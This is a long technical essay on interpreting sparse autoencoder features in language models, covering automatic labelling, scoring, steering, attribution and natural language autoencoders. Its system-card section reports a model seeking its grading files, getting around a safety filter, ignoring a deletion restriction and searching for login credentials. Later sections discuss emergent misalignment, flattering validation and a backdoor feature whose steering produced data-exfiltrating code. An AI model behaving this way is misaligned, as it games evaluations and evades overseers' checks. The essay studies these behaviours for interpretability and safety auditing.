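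Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models, each suited to a different purpose. On this view, the general feature and the five specific ones could be related as an organ is to its cells, so feature splitting isn't necessarily a fault. A company would monitor the general feature to record every disclosure its model makes, or the whistleblowing feature if it cares only about whistleblowing. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task.

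Pluralism is the more reasonable position on present evidence, but some differences between dictionaries still need explaining. If the five features are together active on the same texts as the general one, the two dictionaries divide the same cases more or less finely, much as "bird" and "robin" do. If the general feature is also active on variable declarations and none of the five is, the analyst has to explain the extra activity. Pluralism also leaves open what each feature represents. A decomposition that is useful for predicting the model's behaviour could still include a feature that means "tiger or car".

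The interpretability researcher Lewis Smith questions an assumption that both positions tend to make, which Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions that each stand for one concept people can understand. If it were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network. Smith accepts that networks represent many concepts as directions, but doubts that they represent everything this way. It isn't clear which concepts would count as simple, since "dog" might be a simple concept or a combination of breeds. Some units might also be like the counter in a computer program, which tracks how many times a step has run. A counter has a definite job, but no label based on the program's input would explain it.

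Smith also draws on Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A chess program can reliably make legal knight moves without any part that represents the rule, because the rule is implicit in how the whole program works. A language model might handle disclosures similarly, through many small mechanisms that together produce sensible text about priests, customs officers and regulators. Some of these mechanisms might produce a direction that an SAE can detect, and others might not. An analyst could then find one feature at one SAE width, five at another and none at a third, without learning how many concepts the model has.

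## Labels made from the texts that activate a feature

An SAE can have millions of features, too many to study one by one. For nearly all of them, the only hypothesis about what the feature represents is a short label that a language model wrote after reading some of the texts that activate it. Researchers use these labels to search for features, compare dictionaries and monitor models.

### How automatic labelling works

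The method goes back to Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who had GPT-4 label the neurons of the older GPT-2. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied it to SAE features as follows:

1. Run the model on 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text. Record the feature's activity at each token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
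2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activity and show five of them to GPT-4, along with the activity at each token. GPT-4 suggests a label.
3. Give the label to a second model, GPT-3.5, and ask it to predict the activity at each token of ten fragments. Half of these have high activity and half are random.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activity.

The usual measure of the match is the Pearson correlation over all the tokens together:

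$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Here $a_t$ is the real activity at token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ is the predicted activity, and the bars mark averages. If the real activity on five tokens is 0, 0, 8, 2, 0 and the prediction is 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, the correlation is about 0.97. If the predictions are unrelated to the real activity, the correlation is about 0.

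The vast majority of the first labels scored poorly. OpenAI's summary of the work, under the same title, reports labels for all 307,200 neurons, and just over 1,000 of those labels scored at least 0.8.

Predicting the activity at every token is expensive, so later pipelines mostly ask easier questions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat a label as a classifier that should separate active passages from inactive ones. In detection, a model reads the label and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens marked, and the model decides whether those tokens fit the label. A label that picks out the right words but the wrong contexts can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, so comparing the two scores can expose a surface reading. A common score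 for both tasks is balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Pr(\text{yes}\mid\text{active}) + \Pr(\text{no}\mid\text{inactive})\right]$$

Guessing scores 0.5. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling a million features at about $200.

By late 2026, careful studies had moved away from labelling features using only the strongest examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the feature's activity range. A different model then tests the label on separate articles. The passages in which the feature is inactive include harder ones where a similar feature is active.

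Those harder passages matter because random ones rarely show that a label is too broad. Suppose the label "official language" fits every passage where the disclosure feature is active. If only 2% of the random inactive passages are in official language, the label scores 0.99. If half of the harder passages are in official language, because they include leases and court rules, the label scores 0.75 on those.

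Some studies also select which features to label. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which generates labels from a feature's internal representation, has a model judge whether each feature is monosemantic and instructs it to reject features that mix unrelated meanings. The model might reject the disclosure feature, since it could easily decide that confession and customs are unrelated. High scores on the remaining features are therefore little evidence of how common disjunctive features are.

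### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose the disclosure feature is active on 10,000 passages, of which 3,000 are confessions to a priest and the rest are customs forms, fault reports and other disclosures. Its activity averages 2.5 on the confessions and 1.5 on the others, and in both groups it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 20 strongest passages will have activity above about 3.7. The expected number of non-confessions above that level is only 0.03, so the top 20 will nearly always be all confessions. A labelling model that sees them will write "confession to a priest". The label is exact for every example shown, but it misses 70% of the passages that activate the feature. Twenty random active passages would include about six confessions, and the chance that all 20 were confessions is $0.3^{20}$, or about one in 30 billion.

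The score may not reveal the problem, because it depends on how the researcher picks the active test passages. The table assumes that the label fits none of the inactive passages.

| Active passages in the test | Share the label fits | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The strongest only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the strongest, half random | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Random only | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Correlation has the same weakness. If we treat activity as on or off, this label's correlation with the feature over a large representative sample is about $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$. But if the feature is active in one fragment in 1,000, five random fragments will include an active one only 0.5% of the time. A test made of top fragments and five random ones would almost always give the label a perfect score. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* says that random fragments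 would be better in a large enough sample, but its tests used only 640 tokens per feature, and that few random tokens would seldom include strong activity.

Sampling passages from the whole range of a feature's activity helps, but Paulo and colleagues found that it can produce labels too broad to be informative. Sampling can also miss less common contexts. If customs forms make up 5% of the active passages, a random sample of 40 will include none of them about 13% of the time.

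*How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a 2026 forum post, tested labels for 40 features of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Each label was based on a feature's top five examples and tested on the next ten. The scores were close to chance. One label mentioned Redbubble, a print-on-demand marketplace, which was the subject of that feature's top three examples. The fourth resembled a page from a shop selling honey, the seventh was a software release note, and the eighth was an article about an Indian forest bandit. Anyone who had read only the first three would have thought the feature unusually easy to label. Forty features is a small sample, and the author suspects that the scoring may be partly at fault.

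### The BERT illusion and later checks

Even a label that fits all the strongest examples in one collection of texts may fail in another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in an early Google language model (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 in the model's final layer were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia sentences, the same neuron seemed to respond to dated historical events. In novels, the sentences that activated it most described characters taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

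The researchers then showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of random sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets chosen using random directions in the activation space, so the result for neurons is not good evidence that the neurons stood for something. Across four collections of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. This doesn't mean that a typical neuron had 2.5 contents, since random directions show patterns too.

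Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours with a common subject. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences in each are a different group of neighbours. And people sometimes see patterns that aren't there. The researchers did find some consistent directions. For about 2% of the neuron-word pairs they checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent along the neuron's direction in all four collections, far more often than chance would produce.

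Unlike these neurons, an SAE feature is inactive on most text, so the illusion may be weaker for features. But the recommendation to use several collections of text still applies. An analyst with only court transcripts would probably label the disclosure feature "testimony", and one with only medical records might label it "patient history".

Later checks found problems with both the labels and their scores. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each GPT-4 label as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates.

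Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, showed that a rule can pass a fuzzing test without using the label. In stored tests of 500 GPT-2 features, the software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive passages but only 1.9 in active ones. A rule that was given the number of marks on the inactive passages and only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models given the labels reached 0.838. Chen also cites two studies in which SAEs scored nearly as well as usual when they had random directions or came from untrained models, much as random directions did in BERT.

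The labels still carry some information about the features. In passages without such clues, predictions from the real labels had an average correlation of 0.331 with the feature's activity, against 0.013 for shuffled labels. Chen also did not show that published rankings of features were wrong. But a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label can score 0.97.

### Coffee, coffins and exposure

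*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) compares features' labels with what the features do. The researchers tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings about Claude 3 Sonnet on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using existing SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the labels from texts that activate the features. To represent a concept, a feature must meet two conditions: it must be active when the concept appears in the input, and changing it must change the part the concept plays in the output. The researchers tested the second condition by steering, which means strengthening a feature with a positive coefficient or weakening it with a negative one while the model writes.

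Several features passed, including one in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", which was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. With this feature at a coefficient of 2, the model's answer for its favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. Features for regret, conditional phrases and lists also behaved as labelled. With the regret feature at 10, the model continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with "the day I lost my sight".

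Three others did not match their labels:

| Label | Unexpected activity | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | Photographic exposure | At −10, a photographer adjusts "the way a picture looks" instead of its exposure, and a text about chemical experiments no longer recommends protective glasses |
| "references to coffee" (layer 29) | "Coffin" | At −20, five people at a funeral lower a "casket" instead of a "coffin" |
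| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | "Morsel", "morals" | At 10, the model names Morocco instead of Algeria as a North African country; at 15, it continues "My day starts" with "in the morning" |

Labels written by models don't always distinguish a shared word fragment from a pair of subjects. For example, o4-mini labelled a feature in layer 1 "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins", but the feature may represent only the letters "coff". The evidence supports this surface reading, because coffee and coffins have nothing else relevant in common, and steering removed those letters while leaving the meaning intact. A disjunctive reading, on which the feature represents coffee or coffins, is still possible. Testing the feature on "coffer" would help, since only the surface reading predicts activity there.

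The Morocco feature also looks like a detector for a word fragment. Steering with it on the question about North Africa produced exactly the result expected from its label, so a researcher who tested only that question would have confirmed a wrong label.

The exposure feature is harder to classify. The photography result fits the surface reading, since the word "exposure" disappeared and the meaning stayed. But the chemistry text lost its safety advice, and the part of the original advice that Ronge and colleagues print doesn't contain the word. This suggests some connection with hazards, although one pair of outputs is weak evidence because almost any intervention changes how a text continues.

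The feature might also represent a single concept, being subjected to something that leaves an effect, as when loud noise affects the ears, new ideas affect a person's outlook or light affects film. German text could help distinguish these readings, because German uses "Belichtung" for photographic exposure and "Exposition" for exposure to a hazard. If the feature were active on both words, that would favour a shared meaning or two separate meanings over a feature for the English word "exposure". If it were active only on "Exposition", that would suggest that o4-mini's label was roughly right and that the English word caused the feature to activate mistakenly on photography. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature combines several concepts, the label is wrong or the steering failed.

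In another case, the label may be too narrow. A feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison". Ronge and colleagues consider it too sensitive to context to be interpretable under its present label. The label "something that somebody drinks" would cover both the coffee and the poison, but so would a rule based only on the preceding words. "She swallowed the hemlock" would be a better test because it describes drinking without using "cup of" or "drank".

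Labels also distinguished poorly between features. Five features in layer 18 have labels that mention coffee or something close to it, such as café culture or coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label and compared the features' rescaled activity on them. The matching feature was the most active in only two of the five sets. Three features in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but differed in both activity and steering effects.

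In the most extreme mismatch, a feature labelled as references to climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens. If one token in 100 came from a text about climate change, the label would cover about 1% of the feature's activity.

Steering sometimes produced something other than what the label named, even when the label seemed reasonable. Strengthening a tennis feature by 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at 5 but tea at 6. Strengthening a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin.

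Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand and usually show one output per setting, so we can't use their results to estimate what proportion of labels are wrong. They argue that even a few failures this easy to find matter if features are to be used for safety. That is a fair concern about a monitor or control built on one label. More broadly, they recommend concentrating on what features do to the output. This would help with control but wouldn't resolve the exposure case, where the effects of steering can be interpreted in more than one way.

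### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the model's whole activation vector at one token, so nobody has to choose examples for a feature. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. Each consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives a vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the copy's earlier layers, reads those paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector. Training improves both models by reducing the squared distance between the original vector $\mathbf{h}$ and the rebuilt one $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

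$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average vector $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score means that the description contains a lot of information about the vector. In principle, the two models could pass it in a private code that only looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

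A good score doesn't show that every statement in a description is true. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a particular source that the passage never mentioned. Such false claims were common and did not become rarer as the score improved during training. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens.

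The score also can't establish what a feature represents. The reconstructor is built from the model's own earlier layers, so a description that resembles the original text may produce a similar vector for much the same reason the text did. "A penitent confesses to a priest" could score well whether the model has a general representation of disclosure, a list of cases or a detector for religious vocabulary. A single feature also has little effect on the score. If the disclosure feature accounts for 1% of the variance, leaving it out of the description lowers the score by about 0.01.

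The descriptions also get some of their wording from summaries that the NLAs learned from before the main training. In these summaries, Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. Some of the themes may therefore reflect Claude's expectations about language models.

Stronger evidence comes from editing a description, rebuilding a vector from each version, and steering the model with the difference between the two vectors. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme, along with related words, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This shows that the description captured something that affects the output, which the reconstruction score alone does not show.

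The forum post with the Redbubble feature also tests labels made from NLA descriptions of each feature's top examples. These labels scored no better than the ordinary ones.

### Labelled features in the Claude Mythos Preview system card

Anthropic relied on feature labels to search records of Claude Mythos Preview's training for worrying behaviour, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). It started with a list of concepts, such as deception and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored), and used pairs of contrasting texts to find features that matched them. It then flagged any record in which a feature's highest activity was above the 99th percentile for a comparison set.

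About 1% of ordinary records will pass such a threshold for any one feature. With 100 independent features, 63% would pass the threshold for at least one, so a flag alone is weak evidence until somebody reads the record. Anthropic had Claude group the flagged records, discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and reviewed the most worrying ones by hand.

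Discarding these groups was necessary even if the labels were correct. A feature for text about manipulation should be active on a novel about a swindler, but Anthropic wanted to know whether the model itself was manipulating anyone.

In one flagged record, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files that would reveal how its work would be graded. The record shows the search, so the finding doesn't depend on the label being exactly right. The label matters much more in another case, where the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool to do so, and emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it considered emptying them. Anthropic says the model internally represented ignoring this restriction as morally wrong, and worries that training on such episodes could teach it to ignore other restrictions.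 If the feature stands for something broader, such as regrettable or irreversible actions, the model may not have represented any wrongdoing.

Elsewhere, Anthropic interprets its labels more cautiously. When a safety filter blocked a risky setting and the model planned to get around the filter, features for policy violation and secrecy were active, but verbalizer descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check and were not evidence that the model thought this was wrong. The same caution would be appropriate when interpreting the guilt feature's label.

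Labels were also a poor guide to what happened when Anthropic changed a feature. In a case where the model had searched for login credentials, strengthening its "unsafe and risky code" feature made it search less, often because it refused to continue. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the act and a negative connotation. The label may describe the subject correctly, but anyone who took it to mean an urge to write risky code would have predicted that the model would search more.

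### The theory of content behind the scores

A method that judges a label by how well it predicts activity assumes an informational theory, on which a feature's content is what its activity goes along with. But the standard scores correspond to different versions of that theory. In the invented sample of 10,000 passages, the feature was active on 300 of 500 disclosures, including 95 of 100 confessions to a priest, and on 50 of 500 variable declarations. If a scoring model applies each label perfectly, and we treat activity as on or off, the scores are:

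| Label | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confession to a priest | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Disclosure | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Disclosure or variable declaration | 0.97 | 0.57 |

The disjunction scores higher on detection, while disclosure scores higher on correlation, so two researchers with identical data could assign the feature different contents because they chose different scores. Covering the last 50 active passages raises the disjunction's balanced accuracy. The disjunction also covers 450 inactive variable declarations, but these barely lower its balanced accuracy because they are a small share of all the inactive passages. They lower its correlation more.

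Correlation gives the more sensible answer here, but neither score solves the distance problem, because "somebody discloses something" and "the text describes a disclosure" fit the same passages. A correct label also gets a lower score on both measures when the feature misfires.

Neither score measures what the feature does to the rest of the model. OpenAI's summary of the first labelling work gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and the activating texts would be the same in both cases. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words to do with reputation. No simple description fits the texts in which it is active, and its detection score is only 0.6. On Millikan's or Shea's theory, the feature's effect on the output could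 be the best clue to what it represents.

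## Evidence from intervening on a feature

Researchers can learn how a feature affects the output by changing its value while the model runs. The table lists three ways to do this, along with attribution, which estimates the effect without making the change. In the table, $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector at a token, $f$ is the feature's activity there, and $\mathbf{d}$ is the feature's direction, with length 1. The researcher chooses a measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the word "penance", and the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ gives the rate at which that measure changes as $\mathbf{x}$ moves in any direction.

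| Method | What the researcher computes | What a positive result shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation | The output when $\mathbf{x}$ becomes $\mathbf{x} - f\,\mathbf{d}$ | This output, on this text, needed the feature |
| Steering | The output when $\mathbf{x}$ becomes $\mathbf{x} + (c - f)\,\mathbf{d}$, for a chosen value $c$ | Setting the feature to $c$ suffices for the output, given the rest of the model and the text |
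| Interchange intervention | The output on text B when $\mathbf{x}_B$ becomes $\mathbf{x}_B + (f_A - f_B)\,\mathbf{d}$ | The feature carries the variable in which texts A and B differ |
| Attribution | $f\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d})$, an estimate of the effect of ablation | The feature contributed to this output here |

Suppose the model has just read the penitent's confession and gives "penance" a probability of 0.3. If ablating the disclosure feature lowers this to 0.1, the prediction depended partly on the feature. If raising the feature during a recipe makes the model bring in a food inspector, raising it is enough to introduce an authority, at least in recipes. For an interchange intervention, text A might describe a traveller telling a customs officer what is in her bag, and text B the same traveller telling a fellow passenger. If setting the feature to its value from text A makes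 the model continue text B as though the passenger could impose a fine, the feature carries information about the listener's authority. The two texts should differ in as little else as possible. Replacing a priest with a friend, for example, would remove the religious setting along with the authority.

A negative result is harder to interpret. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites evidence that parts of a network that normally do nothing can take over when a researcher removes another part. The model might therefore still predict "penance" after the ablation, even though the disclosure feature was responsible for that prediction beforehand.

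Researchers use attribution because ablation is slow. Ablating a thousand features takes a thousand runs of the model, whereas a single gradient calculation gives a score for every feature. Templeton and colleagues compared the two methods on two prompts. One asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which required connecting Bryant to Los Angeles, then to California and Sacramento. The feature for Bryant's team, the Lakers, had one of the five largest ablation effects, but 69 other features were more active on the prompt. Eight of the ten features with the highest attributions were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. Across the two prompts, ablation effects correlated at about 0.81 with attribution but only 0.12 with activity. Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt somewhat cherry-picked,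 so these figures may not generalise.

Attribution underestimates a feature's effect where that effect has levelled off. Suppose the output measure follows the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, and the feature's activity is 6. The slope there is about 0.0025, so the estimated effect of removing the feature is $6 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.015$. Removing it would lower the measure by about 0.5, from nearly 1 to 0.5.

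### OpenAI's "provocative" feature

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, December 2025) describes a feature whose causes and effects suggest different labels. The researchers studied two misbehaving models. One had received extra training on inaccurate health information and then behaved badly on other subjects too, a pattern called emergent misalignment. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, which the researchers call undesirable validation.

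For each model, they collected pairs of answers to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable. There were 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second. They then gave every feature a score for each answer:

$$\delta = -(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\big((\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}\big)$$

This is attribution with two changes. The gradient $\mathbf{g}$ is now the gradient of the loss on the whole answer, so the minus sign makes the score positive when the feature made the answer more likely. The baseline is $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$, the average activation vector over many prompts, instead of zero. They averaged the score over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the score for the acceptable answer. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the right-hand factor is the same for both. A feature therefore ranks highly if the prompt has already moved the activation vector in the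 feature's direction and moving that way makes the bad answer more likely relative to the acceptable one. The gradient alone would also pick out features that could have caused the bad answer but were not active.

The same feature ranked first in both studies. The researchers then steered with each of the top 100 features, and with another 100 for each study whose activity differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. GPT-5 graded the answers. In separate models that didn't have the problem, strengthening the top feature increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. No other feature they tested had as large an effect on either behaviour.

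Three kinds of evidence suggest three descriptions of this feature. The output tokens closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil". GPT-5 summarised the web passages that activate it most as long political arguments, including "emotionally charged public commentary". GPT-5 described the text that models wrote when steered with the feature as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". Dupre la Tour and Mossing named the feature "provocative", after its effects.

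Which label is right depends on the theory of content. If a feature means whatever reliably activates it, the best label is "political argument". The nearest tokens reflect only the feature's direct contribution to the next word, not its effects through later layers, so they alone would not settle the label under any of the theories considered earlier. If content depends on how a feature's consumers use it, the best label is closer to "provocative". On Millikan's version of this view, though, content depends on the effect that led training to keep the feature. Heated commentary is usually followed by more of the same, so the feature could have lowered the loss by making heated language more likely. Its content would then be roughly "this text is heated", and the two kinds of bad behaviour would be by-products, as a heart's thumping is a by-product of pumping blood.

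"Heated or over-the-top language" is probably the best label on this evidence, because it fits the political commentary, the tokens and the steered text. It could also explain the undesirable validation, since lavish agreement is over the top too. This would then be a case of the surface reading, with the feature tracking a register. Comparing the feature's activity on a calm analysis of tax policy and a furious column about a referee would help test the label. If the feature is active only on the column, the political subject was incidental.

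The two behaviours give little support to the idea that the feature represents "misalignment or flattery", because a single cause can have several effects, as when alcohol makes people both unsteady and talkative. The two effects may also not be fully separate, since GPT-5 may have graded some answers as misaligned partly for their tone. Rewriting the steered answers in a calm tone, with the same advice, and grading them again would show how much of the 53% remains.

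An auditor who relied on labels made from activating texts to find features about harmful advice or flattery would have missed the one labeled "political argument".

### The backdoor feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a feature whose causes and effects match much better. It is active on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. Although the SAE had learned from text alone, the feature is also active on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (which secretly record typing) and jewellery with a USB drive inside. When the researchers set the feature to a high value, Claude wrote code that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it.

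A discussion of code and a picture of a hidden camera have no words in common, so the surface reading is unlikely. They share the idea of a concealed way to get at something, and the steered code contained one. Neander's theory bases a feature's content on what the earlier layers respond to, and Millikan's bases it on what the later layers do, so the two theories would give this feature similar contents. It is unclear how broad that content is, because "secret surveillance" would cover the same pictures and code. Testing whether the feature activates on text about a secret passage in a castle could help decide between the broader and narrower contents. Templeton and colleagues also chose the pictures by hand, so other kinds of picture might activate the feature too.

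In the steered code, Claude added helpful comments and used the variable name "socket_backdoor", which nobody trying to hide a backdoor would do. This also suggests that the feature represents the subject of backdoors and not an intention to conceal one. A separate feature for unsafe code is active on security vulnerabilities. When Templeton and colleagues set it to five times its maximum, Claude wrote code that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text and never released the memory, and nothing in the code drew attention to either mistake.

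The feature for errors in code passed a more demanding test, because steering worked in both directions. It is active on misspelt variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs, but not on typos in English prose. Raising it on correct code made Claude invent an error message. Pushing it below zero on faulty code made Claude predict what the program would have produced without the bug. Steering a feature that only detected odd spellings would be unlikely to have these effects.

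### Labels built from outputs

The "provocative" feature got its name from researchers who studied its effects by hand. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, produce labels from outputs automatically. One of their methods, VocabProj, uses the matrix $W_U$ with which a model turns its final activation vector into a score for every token:

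$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before this step. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest entries in $\mathbf{w}$ and suppresses those with the lowest. A language model receives 50 tokens from each group and writes a label for the feature. The other method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value on 32 random passages and finds the tokens whose scores change most. It is slower but includes the effects of later layers.

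One example is a feature that is active on text about competition in business and finance and promotes words about war. Together, these two facts suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based on only the activating texts or only the promoted words would not have described the feature well.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested feature labels in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote sentences to fit the label, and the label passed if these activated the feature more than neutral sentences did. In the output test, a judge model was given three sets of steered text, only one of which was produced by steering with the feature, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Labels based on activating texts did better on the input test, while labels based on outputs did better on the output test, and many of the gaps were large,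 up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels based on both kinds of evidence generally did best.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar for 41% of them and had no clear relation for 13%. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example, and for another 23% the output label was broader. This last group gives some support to the single-concept reading, because it suggests that outputs can be used to correct a label that is too narrow. For instance, if the disclosure feature's strongest examples were all confessions to a priest, output tokens such as "fine" and "investigation" would show that a label based on those examples was too narrow. The proportions may overstate how often the labels agree, since the researchers compared only labels that had passed both tests.

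Output labels can also help find texts that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had shown no activity on a large collection of text and wrote prompts based on the features' outputs. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the running total that passes between layers, but only 9% of those from multilayer perceptrons. In nearly three-quarters of the successes, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough, so many of these features may respond to particular words.

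### Input features and output features

The tokens that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes are often different because features do different jobs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which push the model towards particular words. They start from a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that a VocabProj-style calculation ranks highest for the feature. If $T$ is the set of tokens on which the feature is most active, the input score is the share of $T$ that also appears in $\ell$:

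$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they strengthen the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the token in $\ell$ that the model now ranks highest. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

and subtract the value of $P$ without steering.

Among 100 features scored from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, those in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored high on both. A feature in layer 8 of one model is active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost exactly zero. Intervening on it at moderate strengths had no clear effect, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over. A feature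 in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it was intervened on at a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

Arad and colleagues count the "primary" feature as a steering failure, which is fair if the aim is to control the model. But the result is also informative about what the feature represents. Steering with it produced "school", which often follows "primary", so the later layers responded as if the word "primary" had just occurred. A researcher who expected the feature to produce its own label would have missed this.

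Middle layers scored low on both measures. Both measures depend on a list of single tokens, so a feature for an abstract concept can score low on both and still do something important. Claude's backdoor feature came from a middle layer, and the disclosure feature would probably be in one too.

Choosing features by their output scores also improved steering, though by less than the reported two to three times. On the AxBench benchmark, SAE steering originally scored 0.19 in one layer and 0.14 in another, and Arad and colleagues reached 0.55 and 0.47 with the best filtering. But their own rerun without filtering scored 0.29 and 0.39, so the filtering itself improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2, respectively. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds, across several methods and tasks, that the features whose activity correlates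 best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it.

### The Jacobian lens

VocabProj treats a feature in an early or middle layer as if it went straight to the output, which ignores whatever the later layers would do to it. In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that takes those layers into account. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures the average effect of a small change in one layer on the model's final activation vectors:

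$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{x}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{x}_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $t$ is the token where the change happens, and $t'$ is that token or any later one. The derivative gives the rate at which each coordinate of the final vector changes with each coordinate of the vector at layer $\ell$. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, they compute $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{x})$ and list the tokens with the highest scores. The same calculation works for a feature, with its direction in place of $\mathbf{x}$.

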